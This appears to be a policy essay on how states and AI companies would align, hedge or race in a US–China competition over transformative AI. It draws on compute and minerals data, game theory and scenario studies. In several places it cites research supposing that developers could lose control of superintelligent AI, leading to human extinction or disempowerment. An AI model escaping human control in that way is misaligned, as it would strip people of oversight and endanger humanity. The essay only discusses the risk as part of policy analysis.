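# How Governments and AI Developers Would Align in a Geopolitical Race over Transformative AI

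## The actors, what they compete for, and the choices open to them

Governments and companies are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than anything in use today. The United States and China lead. A few American companies train most of the strongest models, and many other countries supply the chips, minerals, sites and money required. If this competition turned into an outright race, each of these actors would have to decide which others to help, which to obstruct and which to avoid close ties with. Those decisions would depend heavily on what they expected the winner to gain.

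The actors are competing for what is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make the same comparison for systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. They worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains that matter economically or militarily.

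This difference matters for alliances. A country that comes late to transformative AI might lose markets and military weight over some decades, as late industrialisers did, and might later recover, but one that comes late to superintelligence might face a rival with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Better AI would not necessarily produce such a lead. Barnett and Scher treat turning better AI into a decisive advantage as a hurdle for any national AI project, along with staying ahead, avoiding war and keeping control of the AI. Researchers also disagree about when superintelligence might arrive. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, though he adds that some researchers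 are sceptical.

### Who holds what

AI rests on a supply chain of minerals, energy, chips, data centres, models and applications, and no country controls all of it. The United States is strongest in the later stages, such as models and applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from Europe. People compile the list by hand, and a model counts for every country where one of its authors works, so small differences mean little. The US lead is wider in applications. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from a research institute, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

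Analysts most closely watch compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Published shares of compute vary depending on what is counted. Segal's figures cover clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and date from May 2025. Epoch AI has newer figures in its geopolitics collection and in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| What the figure measures | Period | United States | China |
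|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters (Segal) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Ownership of leading AI chips (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | over 70%, in the hands of five firms | just over 5% |
| Country where AI compute ended up (Epoch AI) | since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |

The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and chips abroad that Chinese firms rent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all China's compute. (A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed divided by that of the H100, a chip that the American designer Nvidia first shipped in 2022, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.) The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected about 24% of China's compute to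 come from data centres abroad by the end of 2026, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). Even with the smuggled and rented chips included, China stays far behind, and a good part of its compute depends on other countries allowing this access or failing to notice it.

Chinese factories will not fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to a processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

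The American position, including Washington's power to deny chips to China, also depends partly on companies that answer to other governments, however. Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The Dutch firm ASML builds advanced lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuits.

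China has the upper hand at the bottom of the chain, in refined minerals. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that it supplies over 90% of the world's refined gallium and graphite. For rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts the top refiner's share at 85% in 2025, down from over 90% in 2023, after new American projects and growth in Malaysia. Beijing has already used this position. In December 2024 it restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers read as retaliation for American chip controls. It has since suspended that ban until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and a broader set of rare earth controls until 10 January, according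 to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The IEA calculates that the broader controls, if fully implemented, could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. That figure covers cars, energy, defence and high technology together, so it measures China's general leverage rather than its hold over AI in particular.

Middle powers are states with real resources or influence that cannot match the United States or China at the frontier. Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among them. Each hopes to depend less on Washington and Beijing by becoming hard to replace in some layer of the AI supply chain. Segal doubts that this will be enough. If frontier models keep requiring vast amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI speeds up AI research, the followers may never catch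 up. A state without a frontier model can still have bargaining power if it can withhold something others need. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is not an AI power, but its export restrictions were the main reason cobalt prices rose by around 130%, according to the IEA.

Companies own most of what gives the United States its lead. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the best capability of the day, and for now the leading ones are companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges for the top two overlap, so their order is uncertain. Private investment in AI is also far larger than public research funding.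 According to Segal, Washington put about 3.3 billion dollars into nondefence AI research in fiscal 2025, while private American investment exceeded 109 billion in 2024. The firms' interests do not always match the state's. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran.

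Yet these developers depend on others too. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud suppliers. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Some suppliers are also competitors. Google and SpaceX both compete with Anthropic and rent chips to it. Such a supplier can decide which developers grow, but it earns money from several of them at once, so it has a reason not to take sides.

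The remaining group is made up of start-ups, universities, nonprofits and loose communities that develop AI but cannot count on any government for chips, contracts or protection. They are unlikely to lead. Only one of the 95 notable models of 2025 came from academia alone. But they can follow at a distance with small models. According to Stanford HAI, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to those of SpaceXAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Anyone can also start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download and run. Barnett and Scher expect highly capable models to reach the public this way by default and fear what malicious users would do with them. An agreement among governments and large firms would therefore not bind everyone who could matter.

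### The choices, and what drives them

An actor can ally with another by sharing chips, models or rules. The United States is trying to organise such ties through Pax Silica, and China through the World AI Cooperation Organization. An actor can compete by building its own capability and trying to deny the same to others. It can hedge by keeping useful ties with both sides so that it depends on neither. It can defect by breaking an agreement, or by helping the other side while nominally belonging to its own. Or it can stay out, using whatever AI is on the market without building frontier AI or committing itself to anyone who does.

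In practice, actors combine these choices. Malaysia hedges by openly hosting both American and Chinese data centres. But China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch that Epoch AI finds consistent with large-scale chip smuggling. If traders in Malaysia evaded American controls, they defected, whatever their government intended.

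Three drivers push actors towards one choice or another: security, commercial ties and national policy.

Security covers the fear that a rival's AI will become a military or political threat. This fear prompted a rule that the US Commerce Department put into effect on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that qualifying buyers headquartered in the US are exempt from the requirement for those five countries. Concern about China has therefore changed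 the terms on which Washington deals with five other countries and given American cloud firms an advantage over local ones there.

Commercial ties often have the opposite effect. According to iG, Amazon and Oracle have each invested 6 billion dollars in Malaysian data centres, and Microsoft and Google 2 billion each. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese competitor, has six data centres in the country and opened the latest on 19 November, the day the American rule took effect. The Malaysian government expects jobs from all of these companies and would lose a lot by expelling either the American or the Chinese ones.

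National policy means what a government wants AI for. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China is developing everything from chips to applications, but that its policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than to build artificial general intelligence. If he is right, Beijing has less reason to risk a race to superintelligence than many in Washington assume, and more reason to seek customers abroad. That goal could change, particularly if a rival seemed close to a decisive advantage.

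### Two games

Much of the disagreement about how rivals would behave is about which of two simple games they are playing. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back on the most dangerous work (cooperate) or press ahead (defect). In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher numbers are better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection:

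| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A presses ahead | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Here only the bottom right cell, where both press ahead, qualifies. From mutual restraint, either side can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by pressing ahead. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 2*p* to A, and pressing ahead is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Pressing ahead is therefore worth 1 more to A, however much A trusts B to hold back. To get restraint, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties, or by making the game repeat so that cheating now leads to losses later.

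The trust dilemma, also known as the stag hunt, swaps the top two values. Mutual restraint is now worth 3 and pressing ahead alone only 2:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A presses ahead | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now two outcomes are stable, mutual restraint and mutual racing. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so A should hold back if *p* is above 50%. Good evidence that B is holding back may therefore be enough to keep A from racing, even without penalties. But A needs to be more confident when being exploited is worse. If that payoff is −4 rather than 0, perhaps because the side that races alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, A should hold back only if *p* is above five-sixths.

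The swap reflects different beliefs about what winning would bring. Someone who believes that the winner would dominate its rivals and keep control of its AI will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who believes that hasty development could end in disaster for the winner as well will see a trust dilemma. Barnett and Scher hold the second view, since they regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Rivals may also disagree about this. On one pessimistic reading of the tables, a single player with prisoner's dilemma preferences is enough to prevent cooperation, because that player presses ahead regardless, and the other, once it knows this, does better to press ahead too.

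The same tables apply to partners as well as enemies. Two allies who have promised to keep chips from a third country face the same choice, except that the alternative to restraint is quietly selling chips rather than pressing ahead. The tables leave out anything that arises only with more than two players, including the option of changing sides.

### Where forecasts divide

Writers hold five main views about who would side with whom. Some expect two blocs to form behind the United States and China, since nobody else has the resources to lead. Others think most countries will hedge between the two or join forces with each other. A third group expects AI developers to act as powers in their own right. A fourth, more hopeful group thinks rivals will jointly restrain themselves because they all fear what they might build. A fifth expects trailing states to threaten or attack the leader before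 its advantage becomes decisive.

These views differ on a few questions. Would the first to build transformative AI dominate everyone else, and would it share the gains with its allies? Can governments command the developers on their territory? Do countries and companies stay on one side when they could make money on the other? Will rivals slow down together if each suspects the other of cheating? Would any alignment survive a sudden change in who has the best AI?

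## The view that two blocs will form behind the United States and China

People who expect two blocs usually start from the belief that the strongest AI will soon determine who wins wars and whose economy grows. If so, a government needs access to that AI more than it needs trade with both superpowers or a reputation for neutrality. Only the United States and China seem able to build it. Other governments would need one of them as a patron, and each superpower would want its AI companies to work for the nation first.

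*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the present international system as anarchic, the term scholars use when no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace this anarchy with hierarchy. A small country that backs the wrong power today can often change sides later. Under a hierarchy it might never get the chance, so it has a strong reason to find a patron before the race ends.

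### From automated research to a race

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this belief the dominance doctrine. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), the same team then worked out what governments would do if the belief were true, assuming that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development. The model is a chain of reasoning, without equations or data, so its forecasts are only as reliable as its premises.

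The chain begins when AI takes over the main bottlenecks in AI research. From then on, an actor's progress depends mostly on how good its best AI is at improving AI. The team expects this ability to drive every other strategically important capability, including military ones.

The leader's advantage then compounds, because the best AI also produces the fastest improvements. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and the ability of their AI doubles every six months. The leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's. Now suppose automated research cuts the doubling time to one month. Once both developers are on this faster path, the follower is still six months behind, but the leader's AI is 2⁶, or 64, times as capable. A lead can therefore become decisive even if it stays the same length in time. The lead would lengthen if the leader had more chips, and shorten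 if the follower could steal or copy the leader's work.

The leader can then turn its AI into weapons. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the doctrine expect these to include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, and huge coordinated drone swarms. With enough of these, the leader could neutralise its rivals while losing little itself.

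*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that both superpowers will heavily support AI development, either through a national project or by giving private developers public money and protection from foreign spies. It describes three possible outcomes. One superpower may achieve permanent dominance. The developers may lose control of their AI, leaving humanity extinct or permanently disempowered. Or a superpower that is about to lose the race may attack its rival preemptively and start a major war.

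### The Vassal's Wager

Middle powers do badly because they cannot race and can do little to stop others. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's programme by withholding chips or chipmaking machines, but the team expects superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but the team considers nuclear deterrence very unreliable here, because a nuclear threat is hard to scale down to a small violation and nobody could say exactly which piece of research would trigger it.

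The remaining option for a middle power is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the team calls the Vassal's Wager. This works only if the superpower reaches overwhelming AI first, keeps control of it, and avoids war with its rivals. Any odds here are guesses, but the online essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a one in four chance of avoiding a catastrophe that destroys or disempowers humanity if the leading project tries to dominate the world. Even if catastrophe were avoided, the middle power would need to have backed the right project.

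An ally would lose its autonomy even if it sided with the winner. Today, a superpower that mistreats an ally risks losing supplies, customers or military help. A superpower with superintelligence might need none of these, and its allies would then have no recourse if it ignored their sovereignty.

If nobody can hold the winner to its promises, an ally may end up no better off than a neutral country. The wager makes sense if the patron is likely to favour its allies voluntarily, or if the ally's help makes the better superpower noticeably more likely to win. Taiwan or the Netherlands might offer that much help, but a country with few chips, minerals or researchers would be relying almost entirely on its patron's goodwill. The team does not recommend the wager, and its paper *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition of middle powers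 instead.

Allies can get much better terms while their patron still needs something from them. The United Arab Emirates gave up on full technological independence and became the first international partner in Stargate, an American data centre initiative. In return, it got access to advanced American models. Chatham House, a London think tank, attributes the deal to the country's capital, energy and location, and calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". On the model's assumptions, that bargaining power would last only until the United States could do without Emirati money and electricity.

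If AI progress levels off before AI can escape human control or decide a war between superpowers, what drives the model disappears, and the team offers no detailed forecast. It still warns that weaker AI might upset nuclear deterrence or manipulate voters on a huge scale, and that mass unemployment might concentrate power in very few hands. Middle powers whose economies run on foreign AI would also lose much of their diplomatic leverage, because the frontier companies are based in the superpowers. Two blocs might therefore still form through commercial dependence, though countries would feel much less pressure to deal with only one side.

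### Why a patron would want exclusive loyalty

Washington loses little in ordinary trade when an ally also sells to China, but it could lose a lot in a race where gains compound, because a few shipments of chips might bring China months closer to transformative AI. Each power would therefore want its allies to withhold what its rival lacks, which is advanced chips for China and refined minerals for the United States. Markets and talent also matter, because sales help pay for the next data centres and researchers take their knowledge with them when they move.

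The United States cannot deny chips to its adversaries without allied help, as *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper, written for RAND, an American research organisation, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. A single ally that keeps selling chips could undo much of what the others achieve by giving up sales, which gives the United States a reason to police its allies. The American licensing rule of November 2026 already does some of this policing in Malaysia and Thailand. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of national power, also allows for a future in which strategic interest, more than the market, decides who gets compute.

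But demands for loyalty can drive allies away. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, European and other partners fear that the United States could use a "kill switch" on their AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. The council recommends combining American technology with allied technology. That would reassure allies because the United States would depend on them too, but it would also leave them freer to refuse American demands.

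### Companies in national projects

If AI decides the balance of power, governments have as much reason to claim their AI companies as to claim their allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), perhaps through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. He argued that start-ups could not keep out Chinese spies, that no sane government would let a chief executive command such a weapon, and that competing firms might keep racing when safety required a delay.

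The idea had some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". It also warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

The US government may already have the legal means. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies. By monopolising those supplies, the government might in effect ban frontier training outside its own project. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the act. *Fortune* speculated that using it would have been "a sort of soft nationalization", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry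 the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But the leading developers have not merged and still compete with each other, so the central part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has not come true so far.

### The American and Chinese offers

Aschenbrenner also argued for a coalition of democracies. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that a dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and rule his own permanently, because robotic police and soldiers would never rebel. He thought a healthy democratic lead would also make AI safer. With a two-year lead, the democracies could slow down to fix a dangerous system, but with two months they would almost certainly race on. Once they were clearly winning, they would offer China a deal. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposed non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for a non-proliferation regime.

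The Trump administration's version is more commercial. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the Biden administration angered allies in January 2025 by proposing worldwide rules on access to compute, and Trump withdrew them. His administration's strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, aims to turn the American lead into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from free-riding on American innovation. MeriTalk, a news site, reports that the plan offers the full range of American AI, from hardware to standards, to every country willing to join, and seeks to induce key allies to adopt matching export controls. The administration warned that countries it failed to supply would turn to America's rivals, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. In 2026 the administration added financing programmes and a scheme to integrate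 partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology, according to the Atlantic Council.

China presents its coalition as open to all. In a July speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He opposed stretching the idea of national security to put one country's security above that of others. He called for open-source technology, a consensus-based system of global governance and help for the Global South. He said China would provide developing countries with 5,000 training opportunities over five years and set up AI application centres with bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A Chinese research institute contrasts this approach with American "technology bloc formation", according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established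 in Shanghai*.

Openness also suits China. It has so little compute that it would struggle to supply a bloc of exclusive partners, but it benefits whenever a country declines to join American controls. The two offers therefore do not produce two matching blocs, because a government can accept Chinese training and open models while renting American chips, unless the United States makes it choose.

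### RAND's two versions of a divided world

Pavel and colleagues sort possible futures by how many actors lead AGI development and who gains from it. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 26 people, mostly AI experts, and chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood.

| Who develops AGI | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
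| Several actors in a tight race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the coalition scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The United States and its allies adopt it faster, agree on common rules and restrict their adversaries' access to chips, so the gap between the two sides widens. This outcome requires the allies to stay united, the AI to stay under control, and technical leadership to bring a lasting advantage. The RAND researchers say it is unclear whether technical leadership would do so.

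In Cold War 2, AGI stays so expensive that the United States and China crowd out competitors. Each tries to deny the other resources and lock other countries into using its AI, but they end up with roughly equal systems. The researchers count this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge.

Both of these futures are in the table's upper row, where the race is tight. The lower row contains worlds with one dominant superpower, as in The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage, and the war in Mushroom Cloud Computing. Blocs may therefore last only if the race is closer than the dominance doctrine predicts. If one side won outright, the losing bloc could no longer protect its members, and the winner would no longer need allies.

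### Does one factor decide everything?

Critics of the two-bloc model doubt that access to the best AI would outweigh everything else. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) treat that as one of several possible outcomes. A narrow lead could be decisive if progress leads to superintelligence. But if AI remains uneven, excellent at mathematics and coding but weak at judgment or some physical tasks, a country might gain more by spreading AI through its economy than by chasing the frontier. Sullivan and Feldman also ask how easily followers can catch up through theft, leaks or distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). If copying is easy, the leader's advantage does not compound as the two-bloc model requires, and other countries have less need for a patron.

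Physical bottlenecks are another difficulty for this view. The podcast episode *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026) argues that chipmaking and lithography machines become more valuable as AI improves. Even brilliant AI cannot cure cancer until someone runs the trials and builds the production plants, which Europeans, Japanese and South Koreans do well. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* adds that most of these physical inputs lie outside the United States, so much of the economic gain from AI could arise elsewhere, provided other countries keep access to frontier models.

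Defenders of the model can answer that very capable AI would remove these bottlenecks by designing better chips and speeding up their production, but this might not happen soon enough. The model depends on progress so fast that a few months' lead can be decisive, yet it allows superpowers several years to replace their Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean suppliers. If the decisive months come before these suppliers are replaced, the suppliers will still have leverage, unless a superpower can reach superintelligence with the chips it already has.

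Governments also have to believe in the single factor before they act on it. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* finds that neither superpower has settled what winning the race would mean, and that military victory is only one of three competing views. If Chan is right that Beijing mainly wants to put AI to use, China has little reason to demand that its partners break completely with the United States. Governments might change their minds quickly if AI began to automate AI research and the front-runner's work proved hard to copy. Until then, a country that controls something both superpowers need can do business with both.

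## The view that most countries will hedge or join forces with each other

Most governments make separate AI deals with different partners, rather than the single, lasting choice of patron that the two-bloc view assumes. They license a model from one company, rent computing power from another and sell minerals to any buyer. They have little reason to give up trade with one bloc unless they are forced to.

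Countries have also seen the risk of relying on one patron. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) attributes the order to domestic worries about cybersecurity and thinks officials hardly considered the effect on allies. If he is right, a country could not have kept its access by being a loyal ally.

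### Alignment layer by layer

No country controls the whole AI supply chain, so a government can align with different superpowers on different parts of it. It can depend on one for chips and the other for models, or sell minerals to one and buy software from the other. A commentary in Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, applies this argument to the two new AI groupings. Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories, deals with minerals, energy, chips and computing capacity, while the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states founded in July 2026, deals with norms and training. A country can seek both American chips and Chinese training without contradiction, whereas no country could belong to both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, because each alliance promised to defend its members against the other.

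Only Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings, but commercial deals between the two sides are far more common. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, works closely with China on AI and has a $500 million rare-earth partnership with the United States. Kenya, another founder, hosts a data centre project of Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42, and works with Huawei to train Kenyan officials. Membership is weak evidence of loyalty. The Chinese-led organisation had no budget mechanism or binding standards when it was founded, so Kenya gave up nothing by joining.

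Rule-making shows a similar pattern. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Turbov's team expected these bodies to split along geopolitical lines, but they shared aims such as accountable algorithms and data protection, and differed mainly over methods. Turbov also sees ASEAN's parallel dealings with Washington, Beijing and Delhi as a deliberate strategy rather than indecision. However, broad aims are easy to agree on, and policy documents cannot show whether a government would keep working with both sides if that meant losing access to chips.

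The weak point of the layer argument is that models need chips to run on, so whoever controls the chips can attach conditions to everything built on them. A government will keep mixing suppliers only while it gains more from the second supplier than it expects to lose from the first. That expected loss is the probability of being cut off multiplied by the damage it would do. It may be small for a country that mainly exports ore, but it could be very large for one planning a national cluster of Nvidia chips. Washington is already raising the expected loss. The State Department says that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

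How hard the superpowers push other countries to take sides will depend on what AI turns out to be good for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) compares AI to oil and to a weapon. If AI is like oil, both superpowers will want to sell it, and any country with a steady income can buy from both. If it is more like a weapon, they will restrict access to their best models. Other countries will then need a patron, whose trust they must earn by enforcing export controls and guarding the models against theft. In a mixed world, the United States restricts access while China sells its models cheaply or gives them away. A country that chose the cheaper Chinese models might discover too late that it needed the American ones. The events of 2026 look most like this mixed world, in which hedging is possible but risky.

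### Four options for middle powers

The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a middle power could gain some control over its AI.

| Option | What the country does | Examples | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Dominates one part of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | Heavy investment in a niche that may stop mattering; foreign buyers may take the key firm |
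| Align | Commits fully to one superpower | United Arab Emirates | Little room for manoeuvre if the patron's priorities change; loss of the rival's technology and markets |
| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with other middle powers | European Union | Needs trust, a common threat and discipline; still cannot match a superpower's scale |
| Hedge | Combines foreign suppliers and builds its own systems where independence matters most | Japan, Singapore | Needs expert staff; may slide into dependence on one vendor; may make every supplier suspicious |

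Specialising can give a country a lot of leverage, but its government has to guess years in advance what will be scarce and then keep control of it. When Google bought the British AI company DeepMind for over $500 million in 2014, observers saw a vote of confidence in British AI, but Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss.

Winter-Levy and two co-authors (2026) argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that holding a supply chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future they consider. They sort these futures by the speed of AI progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the premium is large, the United States has both the means and the motive to ration its best models. A country that supplies something the United States cannot easily replace then has the best chance of keeping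 access, but few countries have a supplier as hard to replace as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

Hedging has become easier because a country can adapt open-weight models from several sources to its own language and needs. Money also helps, and Gulf sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026). But Chatham House recommends hedging only for countries with deep technical expertise and no immediate threat to their security, and even these countries remain exposed. For example, Noetra, a Japanese initiative with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. Brookings points out that it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still disrupt it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) concludes that the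 available choices change how dependent a country is but don't make it independent.

### Building a frontier model together

Countries could share much more than rules and data centres. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several Oxford researchers co-wrote the paper. It uses the term for countries that have researchers, data and computing power, but not on the scale that frontier development requires. It doesn't list members, though most of the computing sites it counts on are European.

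These countries start far behind. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI clusters equivalent to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint's case for catching up rests on the difference between training a model and running it. Running costs rise with the number of users, but training costs the same whether one country or twenty use the result, so each new partner lowers the bill for the rest. The projected bill, in billions of dollars, looks like this:

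| Hardware and training cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Abecassis and colleagues reached these figures by extrapolating from past growth, in which the cost of training runs rose 2.4 times each year and the cost of clusters 1.9 times. They acknowledge that others expect much higher costs. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, anticipated that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

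For compute, they count on Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 GPUs; a French machine due in 2026; and five European "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. They value the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion. For talent, they note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of these researchers now work in American laboratories, so a partnership would still have to attract them. Members would also share the cost of expert-labelled data, which is expensive and usually private.

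The partnership could focus on better algorithms instead of trying to match American spending. DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier this way with less money. The partnership could also specialise in reliable AI for industries that will not use systems they cannot control. Abecassis and colleagues think this would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, but expect keeping up afterwards to take significantly more investment.

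The compute has been slow to arrive. The European Commission opened its gigafactory tender only in July 2026, and Brookings puts the start of operations at around mid-2028. Five gigafactories of 100,000 chips would also provide just a sixth of the 3 million that Leicht thinks a serious project needs. He puts the total cost at roughly $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
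| 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit domestic opposition, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

Leicht presents these figures as educated guesses. They are much higher than the blueprint's largely because they cover a whole programme, including experiments, salaries and politics, while the blueprint's cover single training runs and clusters. Each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost, according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*.

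Reliable partners may be harder to find than the money. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, because Britain, Japan and South Korea may prefer their own deals with Washington. The United States could also tempt members away with data centres or exemptions from export controls.

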